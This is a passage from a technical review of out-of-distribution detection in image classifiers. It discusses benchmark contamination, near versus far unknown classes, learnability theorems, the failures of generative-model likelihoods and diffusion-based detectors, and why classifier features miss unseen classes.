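| iNaturalist | 88.4 / 97.1 | 88.2 / 96.2 |
| Textures | 82.4 / 98.3 | 85.1 / 92.6 |
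| OpenImage-O | 84.9 / 93.3 | 84.9 / 92.7 |

With the softmax score on ResNet-50, NINCO is only 2.5 points harder than Textures and almost 8 points easier than SSB-hard. From these scores alone, NINCO could just as easily be classed as far. The gap between NINCO and the far datasets becomes clear only with better detectors, which improve much more on Textures than on NINCO. On SSB-hard, the best of the 18 detectors improves on softmax by less than one point.

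Detection rates vary even more between individual classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, Bitterwolf and colleagues' best combination, a Mahalanobis score on a transformer with extra pretraining, missed about 28% of unknown images on average over NINCO's 64 classes. It missed 98% of the photographs of the Galápagos fur seal, which classifiers often label as ImageNet's "sea lion", and 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble bagels. People can easily tell a doughnut from a bagel, so human difficulty is a poor guide to which near classes a detector will miss.

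### What the gap means in use

Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, 9,900 of known classes and 100 of unknown ones. Its operator sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95 of the 100 unknowns. Multiplying each FPR95 value for ResNet-50 by 9,900 then gives the number of false alarms, if each group average holds for the whole stream.

| Detector and kind of unknown | Unknowns missed | Known images flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
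|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, near | 5 | 6,502 | 1 in 69 |
| Softmax, far | 5 | 5,094 | 1 in 55 |
| ASH, near | 5 | 6,270 | 1 in 67 |
| ASH, far | 5 | 1,932 | 1 in 21 |

Replacing softmax with ASH avoids more than 3,000 false alarms when the unknown images are far from the training data, but only about 230 when they are near. In the near case, the detector still flags almost two thirds of the images it should accept. Of the images it flags, 1 in 67 is unknown, a small improvement over the 1 in 100 expected from flagging images at random.

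Few operators could tolerate thousands of false alarms, so most would use the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of known images. The detector then wrongly flags 495 known images whatever the unknowns look like, so the near and far cases differ only in how many unknowns it misses. If the scores of known and unknown images followed two bell curves of equal width, the share of unknowns missed would equal the FPR95 in the table, and ASH would miss about 63 of the 100 near unknowns and 20 of the 100 far ones.

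Real scores are less regular than that. With this threshold, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the softmax score on a ResNet-50 missed 72.4% of unknown images, averaged over the classes of NINCO. Shin and Kim report an FPR95 of 56.8% for softmax on NINCO, using the opposite convention. The two ResNet-50s were trained differently, so the convention may not explain the whole difference. In the example, a miss rate of 72.4% means catching 28 unknowns and raising 495 false alarms.

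### The effect of grouping by difficulty

Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet datasets by difficulty, which guarantees some gap, but its size depends on which datasets they counted as near. If iNaturalist were still in the near group, as in the first version of OpenOOD, the gap on ResNet-50 would shrink from 9.2 points to 3.5 for the softmax score, and from 17.6 to 10.6 for ASH. Grouping by content might therefore produce a smaller gap.

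The far group also contains only photographs, which leaves out some simple inputs that detectors handle badly. Bitterwolf and colleagues created 17 sets of synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones, such as a broken or covered camera might produce. On ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, without extra pretraining, the Mahalanobis score accepted all the plain images as known, while the softmax score rejected them all. Adding such images to the far group would lower the far results of some otherwise strong detectors and narrow the gap.

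### Known classes in the test sets

Benchmarks classify a test image as unknown based on its label, which can be misleading. SSB-hard, for example, includes "rainbow lorikeet" as an unknown class, although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet class. Other images happen to include a known object, such as a plate beside a table knife. The benchmark counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts either kind of image.

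Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets for any object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including in the background, and left unclear images out of the count. Known classes appeared in 41.6% of the images from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures, 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from iNaturalist. The share was over half in Places and Species, which OpenOOD v1.5 does not use for ImageNet.

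Removing these images improved the measured results, especially for the better detector. On Species, FPR fell by 25.6% for the softmax score and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score, both on a transformer. Contaminated test sets can therefore also hide progress. In one photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it, the transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and this counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as detecting an unknown.

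A rough calculation gives the size of the effect on SSB-hard. Let $p$ be the share of test images that contain a known class, and suppose the detector scores these like any other known image. Each of them then beats a known image half the time, so the measured AUROC is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p \cdot 50\%$$

With $p = 41.6\%$, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 58.4% + 20.8% = 79.2%. The best detectors in the table reach 73%, which is much closer to this maximum than to 100%. Solving for the clean AUROC gives 89.2% for ASH on ResNet-50, compared with the measured 72.9%.

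That correction is probably too large, because an image with a known object in a corner may still score as unfamiliar and so lower the detector's result less than the formula assumes. The assumption fails badly on Textures. If a quarter of the Textures images scored like known ones, no detector could exceed about 87%, yet several exceed 95%. The limit would still be only 90% at the 20% contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in a trimmed version of the dataset. So these detectors must be flagging many texture images that contain a known class, perhaps because a close-up of a zebra's stripes looks very unlike the zebras in the training set.

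Applying the formula to SSB-hard, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, but not to Textures, reduces the gap for ASH from 17.6 points to about 10.6, so contamination exaggerates ASH's gap by up to 7 points. Contamination can't explain the whole gap, because NINCO contains no known classes and ASH still scores 12 points lower there than on the far group. Some of those 12 points result from the decision to fill NINCO with challenging classes, so the gap would be smaller for average near classes.

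### New classes or unfamiliar styles

Far images usually come from different sources than ImageNet, so a detector can catch them on appearance alone. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested whether detectors do this. To get unknown classes whose photographs look like ImageNet's, they started from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way.

To build ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of 31,807 images in 637 classes, researchers removed the 1,000 known classes along with every broader or narrower term for them in WordNet. They also removed all living things, because WordNet arranges these inconsistently. For example, it doesn't list "cattle" under "herbivore". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from the known ones, which excluded pairs such as viola and violin, and six hours removing mislabelled images.

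For comparison, they used ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unfamiliar styles, such as paintings and cartoons. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets by each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet image. They measured distance using the features of a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They then used scores from a ResNet-50 classifier to compute each subset's AUROC against ordinary ImageNet images.

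Detection improved with distance, as expected. But at similar distances, the newer detectors separated the restyled known classes from ImageNet better than they separated the new classes. These detectors included the energy score, ReAct (which caps large activations) and ViM (which combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are). Under the label rule, flagging a painting of a known class is a false alarm, so these detectors responded more strongly to changes they should have ignored. However, the comparison depends on distances measured in the separate network's features, and a painting and a new object that are equally far from ImageNet in those features may not be equally unfamiliar to the classifier.

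Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on one photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's prediction did not change, but the detectors scored the image as much less familiar. Its rank among the ImageNet-OOD images dropped by 38.4% for ViM and 39.6% for ReAct.

This sensitivity makes the measured gap larger. Textures and plant photographs differ from most of ImageNet in appearance as well as class, so detectors score higher on far images partly by responding to appearance. SSB-hard images differ little in appearance because they come from the same collection as ImageNet's. NINCO falls in between, since most of its images come from other sources. That may be one reason detectors do better on NINCO than on SSB-hard, in addition to the contamination.

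It may also explain why newer detectors gained so much on far images and so little on SSB-hard. Across nine detectors and 13 network architectures, Yang and colleagues found that newer methods were only slightly better than softmax at detecting the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. They attribute the newer methods' gains on earlier benchmarks to accepting more of the known images that the classifier mislabels, which raises AUROC without catching any more unknowns. Because ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, its results don't show how well the same methods would detect an unseen species of bird.

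## The argument from overlapping distributions

Contaminated test sets and unfamiliar image styles explain part of the gap between near and far results. Another explanation is that some errors on near inputs are unavoidable. According to this argument, near-OOD inputs fall in regions where ID inputs are common. Even the best possible detector would sometimes be wrong there, because the same input could have come from either a known or an unknown class. Far inputs cause no such errors because they lie where ID inputs never occur.

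The claim about ambiguous inputs is sound. Suppose two gull species look identical from below, and the training set contains only one of them. Two identical photographs, one of each species, get the same score, so the detector must misclassify one of them. The claim that near inputs fall among in-distribution inputs is empirical and is the weaker part of the argument.

### Overlap in one dimension

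The unavoidable error is easiest to calculate when each input is a single number. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and OOD scores follow $N(d,1)$. The distance $d$ between the means then determines both AUROC and FPR95.

The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is also normal, with mean $d$ and variance $1 + 1 = 2$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

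$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that an $N(0,1)$ variable is below $z$. For FPR95, with ID as positive, the threshold is 1.645, because 95% of ID scores lie below it. An OOD score falls below the same threshold with probability

$$\text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - d)$$

The last column of the table gives the share of wrong decisions at the best threshold, $d/2$, when known and unknown inputs are equally common.

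| Distance $d$ | AUROC | FPR95 | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% | 31% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 9% | 7% |

Real detectors roughly fit this pattern. On the ImageNet benchmark, the softmax score on ResNet-50 has a near AUROC of 76.0%, which corresponds to $d = 1$. The formula predicts an FPR95 of 74%, and the measured value is 65.7%. ASH has a far AUROC of 95.7%, which corresponds to $d = 2.4$. Its predicted FPR95 is 22%, and the measured value is 19.5%.

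Overlapping scores don't prove that the image distributions overlap, because very different images can share a score. Suppose nine independent features each have $d = 1$, which gives each one an AUROC of 76% on its own. Their sum has means 9 apart and a standard deviation of 3, so it has $d = 3$ and an AUROC of 98%. A detector with an AUROC of 76% may therefore leave most of the available information unused.

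### The best possible test

Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of known and unknown inputs, which describe how common inputs like $x$ are in each group. The best score is their ratio:

$$S_{\text{opt}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no score detects more unknown inputs than the likelihood ratio at the same rate of false alarms. In the example above, the logarithm of this ratio is $dx - d^2/2$, which rises with $x$, so a threshold on $x$ itself is optimal. No detector that uses only $x$ can therefore do better than the values in the table.

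A detector trained only on known inputs can't compute this ratio because its training data don't determine $p_{\text{out}}$, which depends on the kind of unknown input. If the OOD scores followed $N(-1,1)$ instead of $N(1,1)$, the best test would flag low scores instead of high ones, even though the ID data would be the same.

The obvious substitute is to flag inputs with low $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, which is equivalent to assuming that $p_{\text{out}}$ is the same everywhere. In the example, the detector would flag both tails of the ID distribution, below −1.96 and above 1.96. It would then miss 83% of unknowns at $d = 1$ and 15% at $d = 3$, compared with 74% and 9% for the ratio.

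The low-density score does far worse than guessing when the unknowns cluster where the ID density is highest. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The low-density score then has an AUROC of 6%, while the ratio test, which flags values close to zero, has an AUROC of 94%. The low-density score fails because it doesn't use $p_{\text{out}}$. Overlap accounts only for the 6 points between the ratio test's AUROC and 100%.

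### What a detector can learn from known inputs

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call OOD detection learnable if, as the training data grow, the error of an algorithm that sees only ID data approaches the lowest error of any rule available to it. This must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions that might occur. Unavoidable error alone doesn't make detection unlearnable, because the best rule has that error too.

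Their impossibility theorem for overlapping distributions has three conditions:

- At least one of the possible pairs of distributions overlaps.
- The share of unknown inputs can take any value from zero up to, but not including, 100%.
- For that pair, some available rules make almost no errors on known inputs, and others make almost none on unknown inputs.

If all three conditions hold, no algorithm can learn OOD detection. With only one known class, the rules "accept everything" and "reject everything" are enough to meet the third.

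For example, suppose known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and unknown inputs evenly between 1 and 3, so half of each group lies between 1 and 2. If 10% of inputs are unknown, accepting inputs in this shared range as known gives an error rate of 5%, and rejecting them gives 45%. If 90% are unknown, the error rates swap. The training data look the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't use them to choose the better rule.

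With several known classes, assigning a known input to the wrong class also counts as an error. If some known species cannot be told apart, every rule makes errors on known inputs, so the third condition fails. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some of these cases despite the overlap.

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of unknown inputs, but they prove a similar result for it. If every unknown input looked exactly like one particular known image, the best score would rank that image as the most suspicious. The best score therefore depends on which known image the unknowns look like, and the training data can't show which one that is.

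Removing the overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable. If any pair of non-overlapping distributions might occur, detectors based on fully connected networks can learn the task only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition because each pixel value has 256 possible levels. But the number of possible CIFAR images has about 7,400 digits, and the theorem guarantees success only as the amount of training data approaches infinity.

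The result is more favourable when a minimum distance separates known from unknown inputs, which is how Fang and colleagues define far-OOD. If the inputs also lie in a bounded region and the known classes are learnable, the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues approaches the best possible error. For near-OOD, Fang and colleagues say only that some tasks may involve overlap, and they call a theory of when detection is feasible an open question.

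Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, first strengthened the negative result by showing that detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions don't overlap. This holds even if the algorithm may use any rule and may need more data for some distributions than for others. If 10% of inputs are unknown, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 9% on some pair of distributions, compared with 10% for accepting every input. The error stays this high because a finite training set leaves infinitely many possibilities for what lies between its examples.

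They then identified assumptions that make detection learnable when the distributions don't overlap:

| Assumption | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| A known minimum distance separates ID from OOD inputs | The detector can safely accept everything within that distance of a training example |
| The ID or the OOD density changes only gradually | Few inputs lie close to the boundary between the two groups |
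| ID inputs have a density and fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points | The detector can safely accept everything between training examples |

The assumption of gradual change is the most relevant to near-OOD because it allows known and unknown inputs to be arbitrarily close to each other, as long as few of them are. However, using it requires knowing in advance how quickly the density can change, and nobody knows this for photographs of birds. Convexity is implausible for raw images, since averaging the pixels of two bird photographs produces a double exposure.

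Garov and Chaudhuri also assume that the share of unknown inputs is known in advance, and point out that detection can then be learnable even for some overlapping distributions. Errors in the shared region remain, but the algorithm can choose the better way to classify inputs there.

### Do near classes overlap?

None of these theorems establishes whether real near classes overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri write that data with different labels or styles are generally separated, but they don't measure the separation.

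One way to test the premise is to check whether people can tell the classes apart. Suppose a birdwatcher correctly sorts 95% of photographs from an equal mix of a known and an unseen gull species. Overlap can then cause an error rate of at most 5%. In the one-dimensional model, a lowest error rate of 5% means $d = 3.3$ and an AUROC of 99%. If a detector had an AUROC of 76% on the same photographs, overlap could explain only about one of the 24 points separating it from a perfect score.

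People can easily tell many near classes in benchmarks from the known ones. These include the doughnuts in NINCO, most of which even the best detector missed, and all the classes in ImageNet-OOD.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples of both groups can also test for overlap. With CIFAR-10 as ID, Winkens and colleagues measured a confusion probability of only about 15% for leopards, but about 45% for the nearest class in CIFAR-100. The higher figure is consistent with real overlap, at least in images of 32 by 32 pixels, but it could also reflect the limits of those classifiers.

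Some overlap is real. Two species may differ only in their calls or DNA, and a distant bird may appear as only a few grey pixels. A photograph can also contain both a known and an unknown object.

But both the birdwatcher and these classifiers have already learned the unknown class. Their success shows that the images contain the difference, but a detector trained only on known classes may not be able to find it. A classifier can even map two birds that look different to the same features if its training labels never required it to separate them.

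### Generative models and house numbers

If overlap were the main problem, a detector with a good estimate of $p_{\text{in}}$ should at least work on far inputs. Deep generative models learn the distribution of their training images and provide such an estimate, called the likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these models assign a lower likelihood to images from other datasets.

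They trained Glow, a model that computes an exact likelihood, on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, then tested it on the house numbers in SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 averaged 3.386 on the training images and 3.464 on the test images, while SVHN averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so under Glow a typical SVHN image was about $2^{3300}$ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

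The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so the result wasn't caused by a few unusual house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other kinds of generative model, and with models trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN didn't give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

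Ambiguous images can't explain this failure, because a house number is easy to tell apart from a photograph of a horse. For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the difference to the means and variances of the datasets and the curvature of the model. Variance can have this effect because unknown inputs that vary less than the known ones can all lie where the ID density is high, as in the earlier example of the narrow distribution.

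Researchers disagree about the cause. Some explain the failure with typicality, the idea that an input can have a very high likelihood and still look like nothing in the data. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but nobody would ever see it. A detector based on this idea flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Fang and colleagues report that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath rejected this explanation in 2021 and argued that tiny errors in the estimated density are enough to cause the failure, even if the distributions don't overlap.

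### Correcting for the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed a correction for a near-OOD problem with bacterial DNA. They trained a generative model on DNA from known classes of bacteria, and its likelihood separated known from unknown classes with an AUROC of only 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of a sequence's letters that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, but related bacteria often have similar values. An unknown sequence could therefore get a high likelihood because of its GC-content alone.

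Ren and colleagues treat each input as a mixture of background, such as GC-content, and patterns specific to the known classes. They train a second model on copies of the training data in which they have replaced some of the letters at random, usually 10% to 20%. The replacements destroy most of the specific patterns but leave the background largely intact. With the sign reversed so that larger means more likely OOD, their score is

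$$S_{\text{LLR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels. In the invented example below, the first number in each sum comes from the background and the second from the specific patterns.

| Sequence | Log-likelihood, ID model | Log-likelihood, background model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | −300 − 40 = −340 | −300 − 60 = −360 | −20 |
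| Unknown | −270 − 60 = −330 | −270 − 60 = −330 | 0 |

The in-distribution model gives the unknown sequence a higher likelihood than the known one because the unknown sequence has a more common background. The likelihood ratio correctly ranks the known sequence higher. Ren and colleagues report that the ratio clearly outperforms the raw likelihood on images and achieves state-of-the-art results on the DNA data.

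The score has the same form as the logarithm of the optimal ratio, with the background model in place of $p_{\text{out}}$. It would be optimal if unknown bacteria looked like known ones with random mutations. Real unknown bacteria have consistent patterns of their own, so the background model is only a rough substitute.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) criticises the method for requiring a second model and two extra settings, and for relying on both models capturing the background equally well. For DNA, Ren and colleagues tuned the settings on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on bacteria discovered later. They also showed that the settings can be tuned on simulated unknowns instead of real ones.

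### Diffusion models as detectors

Diffusion models, which researchers also use to create artificial outliers for training, can detect unknown images without computing a likelihood. Like the method of Jaziri and colleagues, these detectors add noise to an image and measure how well the model reconstructs the original. A model trained on known images should reconstruct them more accurately than unknown ones.

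This assumption fails on the same pair of datasets. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, found that reconstruction error had an AUROC of only 14.8% with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. They show that unknown images that are easy enough to clean up can have a lower error than known ones.

In their illustration, the known data lie on two parallel sheets and the unknown data lie on a plane halfway between them, so the two groups don't overlap. Under heavy noise, the model can't determine which sheet a known point came from, so its best estimate is an average close to the middle plane. It therefore reconstructs the unknown points better than the known ones. However, a small change to a noisy point near the middle can shift the estimate strongly towards one sheet, so the model's sensitivity to such changes still distinguishes the two groups.

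DUO combines reconstruction error with a measure of this sensitivity, taken from the network's intermediate features. Javid and colleagues choose the layer and the weight of each signal without OOD images, using rotated and flipped training images as stand-ins. The table compares DUO's AUROC with that of EigenScore, an earlier diffusion-based detector.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | EigenScore | DUO |
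|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (near) | 89.9% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 81.0% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (near) | 75.5% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 66.1% | 83.9% |

DUO averages 83.5% on the four near pairs, compared with 79.4% for EigenScore. Each result comes from 500 known and 500 unknown images, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance. Most of DUO's advantage on the near pairs comes from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Another diffusion-based detector, DiffPath, had AUROCs above 99% on both TinyImageNet pairs but only 55.4% and 47.5% on the two CIFAR pairs. This suggests that a detector can tell TinyImageNet from CIFAR by low-level differences, perhaps caused by resizing, without recognising new classes.

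The two CIFAR pairs also test the overlap argument. Overlap is symmetric, so the optimal ratio test has the same AUROC whichever dataset is ID. Swapping the datasets inverts the ratio, which reverses the ranking of the images as the new task requires. DUO's AUROC, however, falls from 87.6% with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset to 65.7% with CIFAR-100. Reversing the sign of the CIFAR-10 detector's score would separate the same images with an AUROC of 87.6%, so about 22 points of the shortfall from 100% with CIFAR-100 as ID can't come from overlap.

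## What a classifier does not learn about unknown classes

Those 22 points must come from the detector, so a second explanation for missed near inputs is that the network may not represent what distinguishes them from the known classes. Training rewards a classifier only for telling the known classes apart, and an unknown class may differ from them in some other way.

Li and colleagues make the fullest case for this explanation, and also published it as a conference position paper, *Position* (2025). They argue that using classifiers trained only on known classes to detect unknown ones is "fundamentally flawed" and has "no easy fix". Training a network only on cars and trucks doesn't require it to learn how to tell a dog from a truck. They don't claim that the task itself is hard, since anyone can do it.

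### Features that training leaves out

Suppose the gulls in a training set all have pink legs and differ in wing pattern. A network can identify every species from the wings alone, so training never rewards it for representing leg colour. A gull from an unseen species with yellow legs and a familiar wing pattern gets nearly the same features as a known species. Scores based on logits also fail to separate the two, because logits are weighted sums of the features.

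Training can also suppress differences that the network could otherwise represent. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes this to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean, and the class means spread out at equal angles. Almost all remaining variation then lies in directions that separate the known classes. With three classes, these directions span only a plane, while with 1,000 classes they can span 999 dimensions, so a classifier trained on fewer classes retains fewer directions in which an unknown class could differ.

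Li and colleagues trained such a classifier, a small convolutional network called ResNet-18, on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training had only required the network to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and the features it used for that evidently fitted dogs as well.

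This case is extreme because it has only three classes, but the dog-breed experiment by Long and colleagues, which used a hundred, supports the same conclusion. The softmax score detected new breeds much better when the classifier had learned the known breeds as separate classes than as a single class. Overlap between the images can't explain the difference, because the breeds were the same in both cases.

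### What an oracle can recover

Li and colleagues tested how much information the features of larger classifiers contain by using oracles, which are test procedures with access to OOD data that a deployed detector would lack. For each of four ImageNet networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the vision transformers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16), they trained a linear classifier on the network's features to separate known images from the unknown ones in ImageNet-OOD, Textures or iNaturalist, and measured its AUROC on held-out images.

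Even this oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues say it fell short of 100% because of indistinguishable features, and they call this error irreducible for any detector that uses the same features.

A second oracle shows how much using too many features hurts a standard detector. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on the features of known and unknown inputs together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC on each unknown dataset. They attribute the gain to the removal of irrelevant features.

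The invented example below shows how the two oracles divide up a detector's error.

| Procedure | AUROC | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Linear oracle | 92% | 8 points from indistinguishable features |
| Mahalanobis, selected directions | 88% | 4 points from other causes |
| Mahalanobis, all features | 75% | 13 points from irrelevant features |

In the experiments, selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the linear oracle.

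A short calculation shows why irrelevant features do so much damage. Suppose one feature follows $N(0,1)$ for known images and $N(3,1)$ for unknown ones, and the other $k-1$ features follow $N(0,1)$ for both. With a single class mean at zero, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared features. It has mean $k$ and variance $2k$ for known images, and mean $k+9$ and variance $2k+36$ for unknown ones. When $k$ is large, both sums are roughly normal, so

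$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{9}{\sqrt{4k+36}}\right)$$

The informative feature has an AUROC of 97% on its own. With 32 features in total, the AUROC falls to about 76%, and with 512 it falls to about 58%, because the difference between the means stays at 9 while the random variation grows.

A detector could avoid this loss by keeping only the right directions, but which ones are right depends on the unknown images. For ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that Li and colleagues selected for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Two existing detectors, ViM and the relative Mahalanobis score, are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only known images. On ImageNet-OOD, they performed better than the plain Mahalanobis score for the ResNets, but about the same or worse for the transformers.

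The word "irreducible" is too strong for what the linear oracle measures, because a more flexible oracle might find information that this one misses. Suppose a feature equals −1 for one known class, +1 for another, and 0 for every unknown image. A linear classifier using that feature can't beat chance, because the unknown images lie between the two known classes, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates known from unknown images perfectly. Li and colleagues describe the oracle as a proxy for the best possible detector.

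### Uncertainty between known labels

Detectors based on logits have a further problem, which is that they measure uncertainty about the wrong thing. A classifier's probabilities describe which known class an image belongs to, on the assumption that it belongs to one of them. If the classes are equally common, an ideal classifier outputs

$$p_c(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x \mid c)}{\sum_{j} p_{\text{in}}(x \mid j)}$$

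where $p_{\text{in}}(x \mid c)$ is the density of images like $x$ within class $c$. The division removes any information about how common such images are overall. In this invented example, the classifier knows two species.

| Photograph | Density in species A | Density in species B | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical known bird | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Known bird, seen from below | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
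| Unseen bird | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 90% |

The softmax score ranks the known bird seen from below as the most likely of the three to be out-of-distribution and can't distinguish the unseen bird from the typical one. The unseen bird stands out only in its total density, which is a thousand times lower. The energy score doesn't reliably recover that total, because the overall level of the logits doesn't affect the softmax output, so training doesn't tie that level to the density.

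Li and colleagues call the two quantities label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty, and show that either can be high when the other is low. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so more than one label is correct. Classifiers' predictions were much less certain for these photographs than for other known images. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

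Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks of CIFAR-10 and showed it dogs. It confidently labelled them trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a softmax score threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted many images of unknown classes, including 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD and 66.2% of Textures.

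Some of their other examples are less convincing. Logit-based scores did no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found known ImageNet classes in about a quarter of a sample from Textures, so some of the confident predictions may have been correct. In a test on text, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of the pairs in the SNLI dataset. SNLI's sentences come from a different source than the model's training data, but its three labels are the same, so it is in-distribution under the label rule and the model was right to accept it.

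Label uncertainty still gives some evidence about unknown classes. The softmax score reaches 76% on the near ImageNet group because an unseen class often matches no known class well. But the connection is indirect and fails for some classes without warning.

### Combined scores, ensembles and larger networks

Combining feature distances and logits should help if they fail on different images. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax score. The sum did better than either score alone on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, did not consistently beat the two simple scores. If an unknown image has the same features as known images, combining the scores can't help, because both are computed from those features.

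Another proposed method measures how much several plausible models disagree. These models can come from an ensemble, which is made by training a network several times from different starting points, or from Bayesian methods, which estimate a distribution over possible parameters. Both are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove. Li and colleagues object that unknown classes don't disappear when a classifier gets more data on the known ones. They fitted a Bayesian linear layer to the features of a ResNet-18, with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes. As the training data grew, the plausible layers converged and detection performance fell towards that of a single model.

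This experiment is stronger evidence against Bayesian last layers than against ensembles of whole networks. Enough data will determine the few parameters of a linear layer, but two full networks can agree on every known image and still disagree about an unknown one. The experiment doesn't test whether they disagree often enough to be useful.

Larger networks help. Li and colleagues compared twelve, from ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained without labels on internet-scale data. On ImageNet-OOD, the linear oracle's error fell slowly with size and was still above 5% for ViT-G/14. The best of six standard scores performed much worse than the oracle, and choosing directions using knowledge of the unknown images closed much of that gap. The largest networks' features therefore seem to contain most of the needed information, and the bigger problem is that the standard scores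 don't extract it.

Across 54 networks, detection with the softmax score generally improved with classification accuracy, but above about 75% accuracy the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so those networks had already trained on the supposedly unknown classes.

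Giving the classifier an explicit "unknown" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unknown" class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### The label blindness theorem

Training with labels forces a network to represent at least some differences between classes. Some detectors use no labels, which saves the cost of annotation. They train a network on a surrogate task, such as predicting a picture's rotation, and then measure how far a new image lies from the training images in the network's feature space. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that this approach must fail when the surrogate task is unrelated to the labels.

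The proof uses mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which is the number of bits that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. It is zero if the two are independent. The theorem models training as a search for features $z$ that keep what the surrogate task $y_s$ requires and discard as much else about the image $x$ as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y_s)$$

The first term penalises stored information, and the second rewards information that is useful for the task, with a weight $\beta$.

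As an example, suppose each photograph shows one of four people with one of four expressions. All combinations are equally common, so identity and expression are independent and carry two bits each. The surrogate task is to recognise the person, and the labels are the expressions. The argument has three steps:

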